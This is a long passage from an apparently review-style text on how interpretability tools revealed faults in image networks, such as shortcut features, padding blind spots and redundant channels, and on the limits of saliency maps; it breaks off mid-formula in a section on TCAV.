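Once someone notices that a network is using a tag in the image, it is easy to reject the tag as valid evidence. It is harder to judge whether a network should use an object's surroundings, because they often help people recognise the object too.

The tench is a yellow-brown fish and one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A practitioner would expect a network to recognise it by its fins, eyes and scales. In *SUMMIT*, Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019) examined how InceptionV1, a widely used CNN, represents the class. Their tool, Summit, summarises a network's responses to all the images of a class in one diagram.

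Summit first finds the channels that respond most strongly. For each image and layer, it ranks the channels by the highest value in their feature maps and records the top channels until they account for 3% of the layer's total. It then counts how many images of the class each channel was recorded for. Hohman and colleagues chose the highest value instead of the average because a feature can be important even if it occupies only a small part of the image.

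Summit next finds which channels feed which. A channel's response is a sum of contributions, one from each channel in the layer before. Summit computes these contributions separately, takes the highest value in each, and records the five largest for every channel. As before, it counts these over all the images of the class. The result is a network of channels with weighted connections, far too large to read. Summit reduces it with Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm that ranks web pages. This favours channels that are often active and have strong connections to other important channels. The diagram shows a synthetic picture of the pattern each remaining channel detects. Hovering over a channel shows the ten image patches that activate it most.

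Summit's diagram for tench had many channels for fingers, hands and people, and none for fish or water in the early layers. The first detectors for fish and scales appeared in the sixth of the nine layers that Summit displays. These responded only to the fish's body, and there were no detectors for its eyes, face or fins. The image patches showed fingers holding fish. Hohman and colleagues looked at the ImageNet photographs and found that most showed a person holding up a tench, presumably after catching it.

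For comparison they chose the lionfish, whose venomous spines discourage people from picking it up. Its diagram had no detectors for people and few for parts of a fish. Channels for stripes and quills fed a channel in the final layers that responded to orange fish in water. Stripes and quills are at least part of the animal, so using them departs less from what a practitioner would want than using fingers does.

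The comparison supports the idea that the hands come from the photographs and are not part of how the network represents fish in general. It does not establish that the network needs the hands to classify an image as a tench. The channels for hands may respond strongly but have little effect on the classification, like the channel for lettering on Zeiler and Fergus's car. Hohman and colleagues did not cover the hands and run the network again, which would have been a more direct test.

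Summit also produced some false leads. Five channels in the early layers looked important for many classes because they responded strongly to almost any picture, one of them to the image's frame. Hohman and colleagues excluded these channels and recomputed all the diagrams.

### Hospital traces in chest X-rays

A network that detects pneumonia ought to rely on signs of disease in the lungs. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They tested the networks on new images from both sources and on images from a third, the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.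 A network that could tell where an image came from would therefore have a strong clue about whether the patient had pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues trained a CNN to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that laterality labels, which mark the side of the body, influenced its predictions. Many other regions of the image also indicated the correct hospital, so covering the labels would probably not have been enough to conceal it.

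The researchers measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

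The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two hospitals separately. The AUC compares pairs of images, one with pneumonia and one without. About 91% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH, so in roughly 73% of the pairs the network could pick the right image just by recognising the hospitals. Zech and colleagues found that even a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUC of 0.861.

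To test whether the networks used the difference, the researchers assembled new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were distributed. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on the mixed test set but not in Indiana.

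This experiment is better evidence than the drop in AUC from 0.931 to 0.815, which could have several causes. Indiana's patients differed in age. Only 39 of its 3,807 images showed pneumonia, so its AUC is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885. The heatmaps are weaker evidence still, because they explain the network that identified the hospital. It is reasonable to guess that the pneumonia network used the same markers, but the heatmaps don't show this.

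DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reached a similar conclusion about networks that diagnose COVID-19. They used explanation tools and, according to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, generative adversarial networks, which produce artificial images. They found that the detectors relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease and failed in new hospitals. They blame how researchers gathered the training images. If the positive images come from one source and the negative ones from another, any difference between the sources separates the two groups.

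They also warn that testing a network at other hospitals is not enough to rule out such shortcuts. The network may stay accurate at a second hospital by using the same shortcut, for instance if that hospital also X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine.

Engineers can avoid depending on a particular network's explanations by examining the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses "shortcut detectives", which are networks trained to detect differences such as sharpness and contrast. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays in a collection from the negative ones with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the collection contains that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection put together by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.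 An engineer can use this method to learn what a network could exploit before she trains one, but only for shortcuts that somebody has built a detective for.

### Searching a network by text

A practitioner using SpRAy or Summit still has to look at pictures and name what they have in common. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use a second model for most of that work. They use versions of CLIP, which turns both images and text into vectors so that a photograph of a palm tree ends up close to the words "palm tree".

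For each neuron (in a CNN, each channel), SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most and crops them to the part that activates it. CLIP turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron. Dreyer and colleagues found that 30 images per neuron were enough. An engineer can type a word such as "watermark" and get the neurons whose vectors are most similar to the word's vector.

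For an audit of one class, she writes two lists, one of valid features and one of spurious features. SemanticLens scores each neuron $k$ against each list. For the spurious list the score is

$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{s}\left\{\cos(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_0, \vartheta_k)\right\}$$

where $\vartheta_k$ is the neuron's vector, $\vartheta_s$ the vector of a listed feature, and $\vartheta_0$ the vector of an empty text. The cosine measures similarity. If a neuron has a similarity of 0.30 to "palm tree" and 0.22 to the empty text, its score is 0.08, and any score above zero counts as a match. A further calculation, related to LRP, estimates how much each neuron contributes to the class. A neuron for palm trees is harmless in the class "ox" if the network does not use it there.

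Dreyer and colleagues listed the features they expected a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet to use for "ox", such as curved horns, a wide muzzle and a large muscular body, and compared the list with the network's neurons. Some of the relevant neurons matched nothing on the list. Inspecting these by hand, they found neurons for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. ImageNet's photographs of oxen often show farmers ploughing. They also found that no neuron matched the Angus or Hereford breeds.

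They then had an image generator make pictures with the suspicious features but no ox. Pictures with only a palm tree, only a cart or only an Indian person hardly confused the network, whose "ox" score distinguished them from real ox photographs with an AUC above 0.98. When all three features were in one picture, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of these pictures. So the features do influence the network, but someone who tested them one at a time could have dismissed each as a false alarm.

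An audit of 26 other ImageNet classes found that the network used spurious or background features in every one, including snow for "shovel" and a child for "screwdriver". This result is hard to interpret. Background features may be that common, but a neuron can also fail to match the list of valid features because the list is incomplete or because the neuron responds to several unrelated things. The neuron labels can also be inconsistent. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 of layer 3 as responding to long-furred animals on grass in one passage and associate it with Indian people in another. That may be a misprint, or the neuron may respond to both.

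Their medical example has a clearer standard of comparison, because dermatologists look for specific signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry, a ragged border and certain colours. A CNN trained on skin photographs had neurons for some of these signs, but also for rulers, blue plasters and reddish skin. It used the plasters and redness as evidence against melanoma and the rulers as weak evidence for it. To check this, Dreyer and colleagues pasted rulers and plasters into clean photographs and gave others a reddish tint. Even after they had disabled 40 suspect neurons, the tint lowered accuracy on harmless skin by more than 20%. This is odd, because a network that treats redness as evidence against melanoma should have classified these images more accurately. The test confirms that the network is sensitive to colour, but the audit may be wrong about how the network uses it.

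### Agents that run the experiments

In the ox example, the researchers had to choose the features and design the test. More recent systems give these tasks to an AI agent. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces SAIA, which proposes a feature that a vision model might rely on, generates or edits images to test the idea, and revises its conclusion if the results do not fit. For instance, such an agent could produce the same scene with and without a ball to find out whether a detector needs the ball to recognise a dog. The same kind of test exposed the horse tag, but a person had to edit those images.

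SAIA did better than agents that do not re-examine their conclusions. In real models, including CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, it found both expected dependencies and others that nobody had reported. Like the engineers in the bird study, the language model behind the agent has assumptions about what goes with what, which can limit the hypotheses it proposes and lead to confirmation bias. This is probably why SAIA did worse on "counterfactual" demographic models, where the dependence presumably ran against those assumptions. SAIA also needs realistic test images, which image generators may not be able to produce for rare subjects.

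Much of the newer work concerns other kinds of network. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) studies vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches instead of sliding filters across it. One of them used graffiti as evidence for "freight car". Switching off the internal feature responsible made the network rely less on graffiti, which is direct evidence that the feature mattered, and accuracy fell only slightly.

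*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) argues that most automated tools attach a description to a language model's internal feature with no systematic way to test whether it is right. Its agent tries to disprove its own descriptions, but weaker language models may fail to improve them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that agents with current tools for looking inside a network have no clear advantage over agents that only observe its behaviour. This finding may not carry over to CNNs, whose channels are often easier to interpret, but it is a reason to compare any such tool with plain image editing.

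### How many of the alarms are false?

The false-alarm rate is hard to determine for most of these tools. Dreyer and colleagues report none for SemanticLens in their main article. Hohman and colleagues name five misleading channels but do not count the misleading findings that remained. The shortcut detectors found no shortcuts in three collections, so they do not flag everything. Calculating a rate requires networks whose faults researchers already know, which was not the case for the well-known discoveries.

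Even a small false-alarm rate would matter in an automated search, because the search covers so many neurons. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 neurons in a layer respond to spurious features, and a tool flags all 20 but also 2% of the others. About 40 of its 60 alarms would be false, so an engineer who collected new photographs after every alarm would waste two-thirds of her effort.

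## What have the tools revealed about filters and layers, and what was redesigned?

A network can rely on the right part of an image and still process it badly. Its filters may lose detail, respond to the border of the picture, or duplicate one another. These faults come from choices engineers make before training, such as the size of the filters and how the network treats the image's edges, so better photographs will seldom fix them. In several cases, researchers saw the fault in a visualisation, changed the design and retrained the network.

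### Smaller filters for AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus trained a redesigned version of AlexNet, the CNN that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, on 1.3 million photographs. AlexNet's first layer applied filters of 11 by 11 pixels with a *stride* of 4, so each filter moved four pixels at a time instead of one.

Zeiler and Fergus found problems in AlexNet's first two layers with their feature visualisations. The "deconvnet" that produces these images reverses each layer in three steps:

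1. It reverses the pooling. As the image passes through the network, the researchers record where the largest response in each neighbourhood was. If the four responses were 1, 5, 2 and 3, the deconvnet puts the 5 back in second place and fills the other places with zeros.
2. It sets negative values to zero, as the network does.
3. It reverses the filtering. Each response becomes a copy of the filter multiplied by that response, and overlapping copies add up. For example, a response of 9 from an edge filter with weights −1 and 1 becomes −9 and 9, a dark pixel beside a light one.

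The result looks like a small piece of the original photograph, with the structures that contributed most to the response standing out.

AlexNet's first-layer filters turned out to be a mix of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The reconstructions from the second layer showed *aliasing*, false patterns that arise when a layer samples an image too sparsely. Suppose a filter's responses to a striped surface at successive positions are 9, 9, 0, 0, 9, 9, 0, 0. With a stride of 4, the layer keeps only the first and fifth values, 9 and 9, so the stripes look like a plain bright surface. If the picture shifts by two pixels, the layer keeps 0 and 0, and the surface looks dark. A stride of 2 gives 9, 0, 9, 0, which preserves the stripes.

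Zeiler and Fergus therefore reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The aliasing disappeared from the second layer, and fewer first-layer filters were "dead". The network's top answer was wrong for 38.4% of validation images, down from 40.5%, and the right answer was missing from its top five for 16.5%, down from 18.1%.

Zeiler and Fergus had a fair baseline, since their own trained copy of AlexNet matched its published error to within 0.1 percentage points. But they changed the filter size and the stride together, and they also added connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet lacked because its designers had split it between two graphics processors. The experiment therefore does not show how much each change contributed. Adding more filters to layers 3 to 5 then lowered the top-answer error by another 0.9 points, to 37.5%. They seem to have found this improvement by trying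 different layer sizes, without using the pictures.

The new first layer has carried over to later networks better than the deconvnet, the method that led to it. ResNet-18, for example, also starts with 7 by 7 filters and a stride of 2. The deconvnet depends on the positions it records during pooling, but many later networks shrink their feature maps with strided filters instead. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) tried the deconvnet on a network without pooling layers and got no sharp, recognisable structure from the higher layers.

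### A traffic light detector with a blind spot

Because a CNN applies the same filters at every position, practitioners often assume that it will recognise an object wherever it appears. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2021) investigated a detector that found a small but clearly visible traffic light in one frame of a road scene and missed it completely in the next, although the car had moved forward only a little and the image had shifted slightly up or down.

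The researchers first averaged the detector's feature maps over many road scenes and found straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes. The researchers then gave the network an all-zero image, so that any difference between positions had to come from the network itself. The first layer's average map was uniform. The second layer's map had a one-pixel border with different values, and in later layers the border grew thicker and broke up into lines. From the eighth layer on, these lines spread towards the middle of the map.

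The border came from *zero padding*. A 3 by 3 filter centred on the edge of a feature map reaches past it, so most networks surround each map with zeros before filtering, which keeps the map the same size. But each filter adds a constant to its responses, so even a blank image produces nonzero values after the first layer. The boundary between those values and the surrounding zeros looks like an edge in the image.

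The detector uses the feature maps of its eleventh layer to score each position in a 45 by 80 grid as "traffic light" or "background". On the blank image, a band of positions near the top had unusually high scores for background and low ones for traffic light. To check whether this band caused the failures, Alsallakh and colleagues took a scene with a traffic light inside the band, which the detector gave a score of only 7%. When they shifted the scene up or down to move the light out of the band, the score was high. They also made test images with a single traffic light at a different place in each, and the detector missed the light exactly where the band was.

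This is stronger evidence than a heatmap alone because the researchers used the maps to predict where the detector would fail, then confirmed the prediction by moving the object.

### Why one side gets less padding

The lines differed from one border to another, which Alsallakh and colleagues traced to layers with a stride of 2. A one-dimensional example shows how this happens. Take a row of eight cells that all contain 5, add a zero at each end, and slide a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 along it in steps of two:

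$$0\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;0 \;\rightarrow\; 10,\,15,\,15,\,15$$

The filter covers cells 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, 5 to 7 and 7 to 9. Another step would take it past the end, so it never reaches the zero in cell 10. The input is perfectly uniform, but the output is lower on the left than on the right. With nine cells, the last step covers cells 9 to 11 and includes the zero on the right:

$$0\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;5\;0 \;\rightarrow\; 10,\,15,\,15,\,15,\,10$$

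The padding still changes the values at the ends, but it now changes both equally. In general, a layer uses its padding evenly if

$$w_{\text{in}} = s\,(w_{\text{out}}-1)+k-2p$$

where $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are the widths of the input and output, $s$ is the stride, $k$ the width of the filter and $p$ the padding on each side. For the nine cells, this gives 2 × 4 + 3 − 2 = 9. For the eight cells it gives 7, so one cell is left over.

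With these settings, the input width has to be odd. The usual size for ImageNet photographs is 224 by 224 pixels, and a ResNet halves it five times, to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. The input width is even at all five steps, so the filters cover the zeros at the top and left but not at the bottom and right. In the ResNets that Alsallakh and colleagues examined, the average filter near these layers was visibly lopsided. An image of 225 by 225 pixels avoids the problem, because the input widths at the five steps are then 225, 113, 57, 29 and 15.

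The researchers enlarged the training images by one row and one column of constant values, which added no information about the scene, and retrained five networks. The filters became much more symmetrical, and accuracy rose slightly in all five:

| Network | Accuracy at 224 by 224 | Accuracy at 225 by 225 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19% | 68.80% | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93% | 70.27% | 0.34 |
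| ResNet-34 | 73.30% | 73.72% | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65% | 76.01% | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37% | 77.67% | 0.30 |

A gain this small could be chance in any one network, but if the change made no difference, all five networks would improve only about once in 32 tries. As a control, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on images of 226 by 226 pixels. Accuracy did not rise further, which they took as evidence that the even padding, not the larger image, had helped.

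The control is weaker than it seems. With a 226-pixel image, the padding is uneven only at the first of the five steps, because the width then becomes 113, the same as for a 225-pixel image. Both sizes end in a final map of 8 by 8 cells, instead of the 7 by 7 map from a 224-pixel image. If the gain came from those extra cells, the result at 226 pixels would look the same. Comparing 256 pixels with 257 would still leave a difference in the final map, so a better test would keep the size at 224 and change only how the layers apply the padding.

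Alsallakh and colleagues ran a test much closer to this on the traffic light detector. They replaced the zeros with *mirror padding*, which fills the frame with copies of the values just inside it. In the example above, the frame would contain fives, and the output would be 15 everywhere. After they retrained the detector by the original procedure, average precision rose from 49.58% to 57%, counting a detection as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half of their combined area. Because only the padding changed, this is good evidence for the redesign, though the comparison covers just one detector. The lower and right borders remained difficult because the input size still caused uneven padding.

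Zero padding is sometimes a better choice than mirror padding. It can make training and running a network up to 50% faster. It also harms classifiers less than detectors, since the main object in an ImageNet photograph is seldom at the edge. Some networks may benefit from zero padding because it provides information about where in the image a feature is.

The lesson still applies to networks that pad their feature maps. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) identified filters that specialise in detecting padding and estimated their share at no less than 1.5% to 3% of the filters in deep CNNs. These networks seemed to use the padding mostly as evidence against particular classes, especially animals. An engineer who fine-tunes such a network and keeps the zero padding will probably inherit those filters. The aeroplane classifier that Lapuschkin and colleagues examined with SpRAy had a related fault,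 and Summit's diagrams also contained a channel that responded to the image's frame. An engineer can easily check for a blind spot by running a blank image through the network and looking at the maps.

### Teaching AlexNet the groups of classes

Visual analysis can also suggest what a layer might usefully learn. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) built Blocks, a tool that displays the confusion matrix for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They put similar classes next to each other, so errors between them formed blocks along the diagonal. Two large blocks, one for natural objects and one for artefacts, contained more than 98% of the errors. Networks often confused dog breeds with each other but hardly ever confused a dog with a vehicle.

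The researchers then tracked AlexNet during training. After one epoch (one pass through the training images), it could already distinguish natural objects from artefacts, but finer distinctions took longer. To find out which layers made the finer distinctions possible, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's features separately. The early layers separated broad groups almost as well as the whole network did, but only the later layers separated individual classes.

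More depth did not help every class. GoogLeNet is deeper than AlexNet and was better at telling similar classes apart, but it was worse at recognising ping-pong balls and horizontal bars. The features in its middle layers classified these images more accurately than its final output did, probably because the objects are simple.

Alsallakh and colleagues used these findings to redesign AlexNet. They gave each convolutional layer a branch that assigned the image to a group of classes, with three broad groups at the first layer and more at each later one. Wrong assignments increased the training loss. After training, they removed the branches, so the finished network was no larger than the original. Its top answer was wrong for 34.33% of the validation images, compared with 42.6% for standard AlexNet. The correct class was missing from its top five answers for 13.02% of the images, compared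 with 19.6% for standard AlexNet.

The paper attributes the whole improvement to the class hierarchy, but the comparison does not establish this, because standard AlexNet had neither the groups nor the branches. The branches also give the early layers a training signal that does not have to travel back through the entire network, and the paper credits this signal with faster training. Training AlexNet with the same branches but with classes assigned to groups at random would show how much the hierarchy matters.

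It is also unclear whether the design would help a modern network. Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen (2026), in *ChannelExplorer*, argue that Blocks does not apply to such networks, because their early layers extract only simple features for later layers to use. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, so its early layers are much closer to the output than those of a network with a hundred. But *ChannelExplorer* bases this objection on observed activations, not on retraining a modern network with branches.

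### Finding channels a network can do without

Several tools look for filters that contribute nothing to a trained network, though a practitioner might expect every filter to be useful. *DeepEyes* (Pezzotti, Höllt and colleagues, 2018) is designed for use during training, because engineers may otherwise wait days or weeks to see the effect of a change. It indicates which layers have settled on a stable set of patterns, so that engineers can check whether those layers are too large or contain useless filters. They can then remove filters that hardly respond to anything. The survey *Visual Analytics for Explainable Deep Learning* (2018) calls this an initial effort at refining the model.

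A weak response is one sign of a useless filter, but a channel that responds strongly to every picture also does little to separate the classes. ChannelExplorer therefore reduces each channel's response to an image to a single number and compares these numbers between classes. If a channel has the values 9, 1 and 0 for a shark, a dog and a cat, the differences between the pairs are 8, 9 and 1, which sum to 18. A channel with the values 5, 4 and 5 gets only 2, although its average response is higher. The tool ranks the channels by this sum and displays them as rows of a heatmap, with the images as columns.

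In the last convolutional block of InceptionV3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, the lowest-ranked channels often responded to the borders or corners of the image, regardless of its content. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues gradually removed channels from this block and tested the network on 50,000 photographs. With up to 74% of the block's channels removed, mean average precision was 0.498, compared with 0.500 before, a difference smaller than the variation between test runs. The network ran about 12% faster on an ordinary processor.

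So the block had far more channels than the network needed, but this does not show that the heatmap is a good way to choose which to remove. On another network, VGG16, the researchers' manual method performed about as well as two standard automatic ones, which rank weights or filters by size. It would also be useful to compare it with removing the same number of channels at random, since a block with so much redundancy might withstand that too.

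The same problem affects their user study. Nine graduate students looked for channels that responded in misleading ways, and all of them chose from the bottom half of the heatmap. When the researchers removed those channels, the network performed as well as before. But if 74% of the channels are dispensable, almost any choice from the bottom half would have passed this test. The students also suggested retraining certain layers to improve accuracy, but nobody tried this.

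Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also changed the network's output. Using the tool, they found that images of oxen formed two clusters, musk oxen and bulls, and that images of bison formed two others, bison in cold and in hot surroundings. They split both classes and retrained the final layer for 1,002 classes instead of 1,000, and accuracy stayed the same. Splitting the oxen makes sense because musk oxen and bulls are different animals. The bison differ only in their surroundings, so the new labels require the network to use the background, which a practitioner may have wanted it to ignore.

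ChannelExplorer works with CNNs and other networks built from image-like layers, including some image generators. It does not yet suit vision transformers, whose internal features correspond less directly to positions in the image.

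## When does an explanation mislead the person reading it?

Engineers and researchers found most of the faults described so far by looking at a picture, usually a heatmap, of what a network was doing. Such a picture can mislead in three ways. It may look sensible but have little to do with the network. It may be accurate for the images the engineer chose, while the fault appears only on others. Or it may show the fault, but the engineer approves the network anyway.

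### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that reflects the network should change if an engineer replaces them with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test heatmap methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They made a heatmap with a trained network, randomised its top layer, and made another for the same image. They repeated this one layer further down each time until no trained layer was left. A method whose maps stay the same throughout is useless for debugging, because it would produce the same picture for a good network and a broken one.

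In another test, a network was trained on images with shuffled labels until it predicted more than 95% of those labels, which it could do only by memorising them. Its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the real labels.

The simplest saliency map is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps both changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but sets negative values to zero each time it passes back through a ReLU, which makes the picture cleaner. It failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed.

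A person looking at such a map could easily miss the problem. Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sudden changes in brightness, on the same photographs. The detector uses no network or training data, but its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. If a map traces a bird's outline, the network may have used the bird, or the method may trace any outline in the picture.

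Whether Grad-CAM passes the test also depends on how similarity is measured. The structural similarity index (SSIM) estimates how alike two pictures look. By this index, the Grad-CAM maps for Inception v3, a large network, were among the most similar to the originals, along with those from guided backpropagation.

Some methods multiply the gradient by the image itself, and their results were mixed. Take five pixels from a picture of a white digit on black, with values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The first line below uses made-up gradients for a trained network, and the second uses gradients for a random one:

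$$\begin{aligned}(0,0,1,1,0)\odot(0.2,-0.3,0.5,0.4,-0.1)&=(0,0,0.5,0.4,0)\\(0,0,1,1,0)\odot(-0.4,0.1,-0.3,0.6,0.2)&=(0,0,-0.3,0.6,0)\end{aligned}$$

Both maps highlight only the digit, because the black pixels are zero whatever the weights are. The values inside the digit differ, and one has the opposite sign, but a reader who sees only brightness would see the digit lit up in both. The same happened with integrated gradients, a popular method that adds up gradients while the image fades in from a blank one. In a ReLU network without bias terms, a common form of LRP is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the image, so it shares this weakness. For the horse tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues used edited photographs as well as LRP heatmaps.

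*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test on VGG16 and found that the deconvnet and some variants of LRP also produced nearly the same maps after the upper layers were randomised. Zeiler and Fergus used the same deconvnet to redesign AlexNet, but their finding concerned the two lowest layers, and the lower error after retraining supports it independently of the pictures.

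### What a passed test is worth

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the result of the weight test depends on the images. One likely reason is that a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of the only object in a picture, because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape, so that the correct map is different for each network. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so the paper concludes that this test gives no reason to prefer one method over the other.

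This is good evidence that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. It does not make the method safe for ordinary photographs, where the maps stayed largely the same even after every layer lost its trained weights. An engineer cannot tell from a single map whether it would have changed if the weights had been different.

A method can also pass the weight test and still be wrong. For example, a program could use the network's weights to decide where to scatter bright dots over an image. New weights would give a completely different picture, so the program would pass, but its maps would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to HiT, a vision transformer, finds that its maps change greatly, and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. *Sanity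 Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests to detectors and treats them more modestly, as a basic check to run before using a method.

### Which faults leave a trace in a heatmap?

Even a map that reflects the network may not help with a particular fault. In their 2020 experiments, Adebayo and colleagues planted four faults and compared the maps from about 15 methods. Most of the faults were in networks that distinguished birds from dogs or identified clothing.

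| Planted fault | How the researchers created it | What the heatmaps showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest | Most methods highlighted the background |
| Wrong labels | Swapped the labels of 10% of the training images | Maps looked much the same with the right and the wrong label |
| Lost weights | Randomised the network's layers from the top down | Several methods gave nearly the same maps as before |
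| Unfamiliar images | Gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or ImageNet | Maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing |

The network trained with the spurious backgrounds classified 97% of empty skies and bamboo forests as if they contained the animals, so it had learned to use the backgrounds. The researchers scored each method's map by its structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal map that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods scored 0.44 to 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All the methods scored at least 0.78 against a second ideal map, but that comparison is too lenient. The second map weights the background by the method's own map of the empty scene, so a method that traced bamboo stems regardless of the network would also score well. Guided backpropagation scored 0.82 on this comparison.

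Wrong labels are hard to see in a heatmap because it shows only where the evidence is. If someone labels a dog as a bird, the network may memorise the image by the dog's face, and the map highlights the face just as it would with the right label. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps was 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. A tool that ranks training images by their influence on the network's loss did better in a small trial, in which the researchers had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find the mislabelled images.

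Two explanations can look alike even when they rank the pixels differently. For the same clothing picture, the gradient maps of a clothing network and a digit network had an SSIM of 0.70, which the researchers count as moderate similarity. But the rank correlation between the maps was 0.001, so their pixel rankings were unrelated. A person comparing the maps by eye would probably notice the resemblance but not the difference in ranking.

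### A hospital tag that nobody suspects

Researchers who plant a background know which part of the map to check, but an engineer who receives a network from a colleague does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this harder case in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For the hand X-rays, from which the network estimates the stage of bone development, they chose the pre-puberty class.

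To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added the cue to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the class with the cue. If 90 out of 100 switched, the network had a "spurious score" of 0.90. They considered a network faulty if its score was above 0.85 and normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every cue and class.

They then gave tagged images to both kinds of network and compared the heatmaps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A useful method should give a high SSIM for the faulty network and a low one for the normal network, which ignores the tag.

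| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For dogs, the two columns are almost the same, and the gradient maps resembled the tag slightly more for the network that did not use it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the network was using it. The problem may be smaller than these numbers suggest, because most of the ideal map is blank and a heatmap gains similarity by being blank in the same places. For background blur, a property of a region with no object for a map to outline, even the faulty networks scored only 0.13 to 0.35.

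To imitate an engineer who suspects nothing, the researchers also compared the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the cue. If those maps look alike, they can't alert her to the fault. The results are less clear than the paper's conclusion that the methods fail. On hand X-rays with the tag as the cue, guided backpropagation had a similarity of 0.75, but the other three methods had 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own scale, so those maps did differ. In practice, however, the engineer has only one network, and the maps of two normal networks trained from different random weights might differ just as much.

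A better argument is that she may never look at an image with a tag. A map can highlight the tag only if the image has one and the map is for the class that goes with it. Suppose 2% of her images have a tag and she inspects 50 at random. The chance that she sees no tag is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. If she suspected tags, she could pick a tagged image right away. She could also inspect the training images of each class, where the tag would be hard to overlook, but she would need access to the training data.

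Concept-based explanations have the same limitation. The researchers tested TCAV, in which the engineer supplies images of a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations, in one layer, from those of other images. This gives a direction $v$ in which the activations move as the concept becomes stronger. The sensitivity of class $c$ to the concept is

$$S_c = \nabla h_c \cdot v$$

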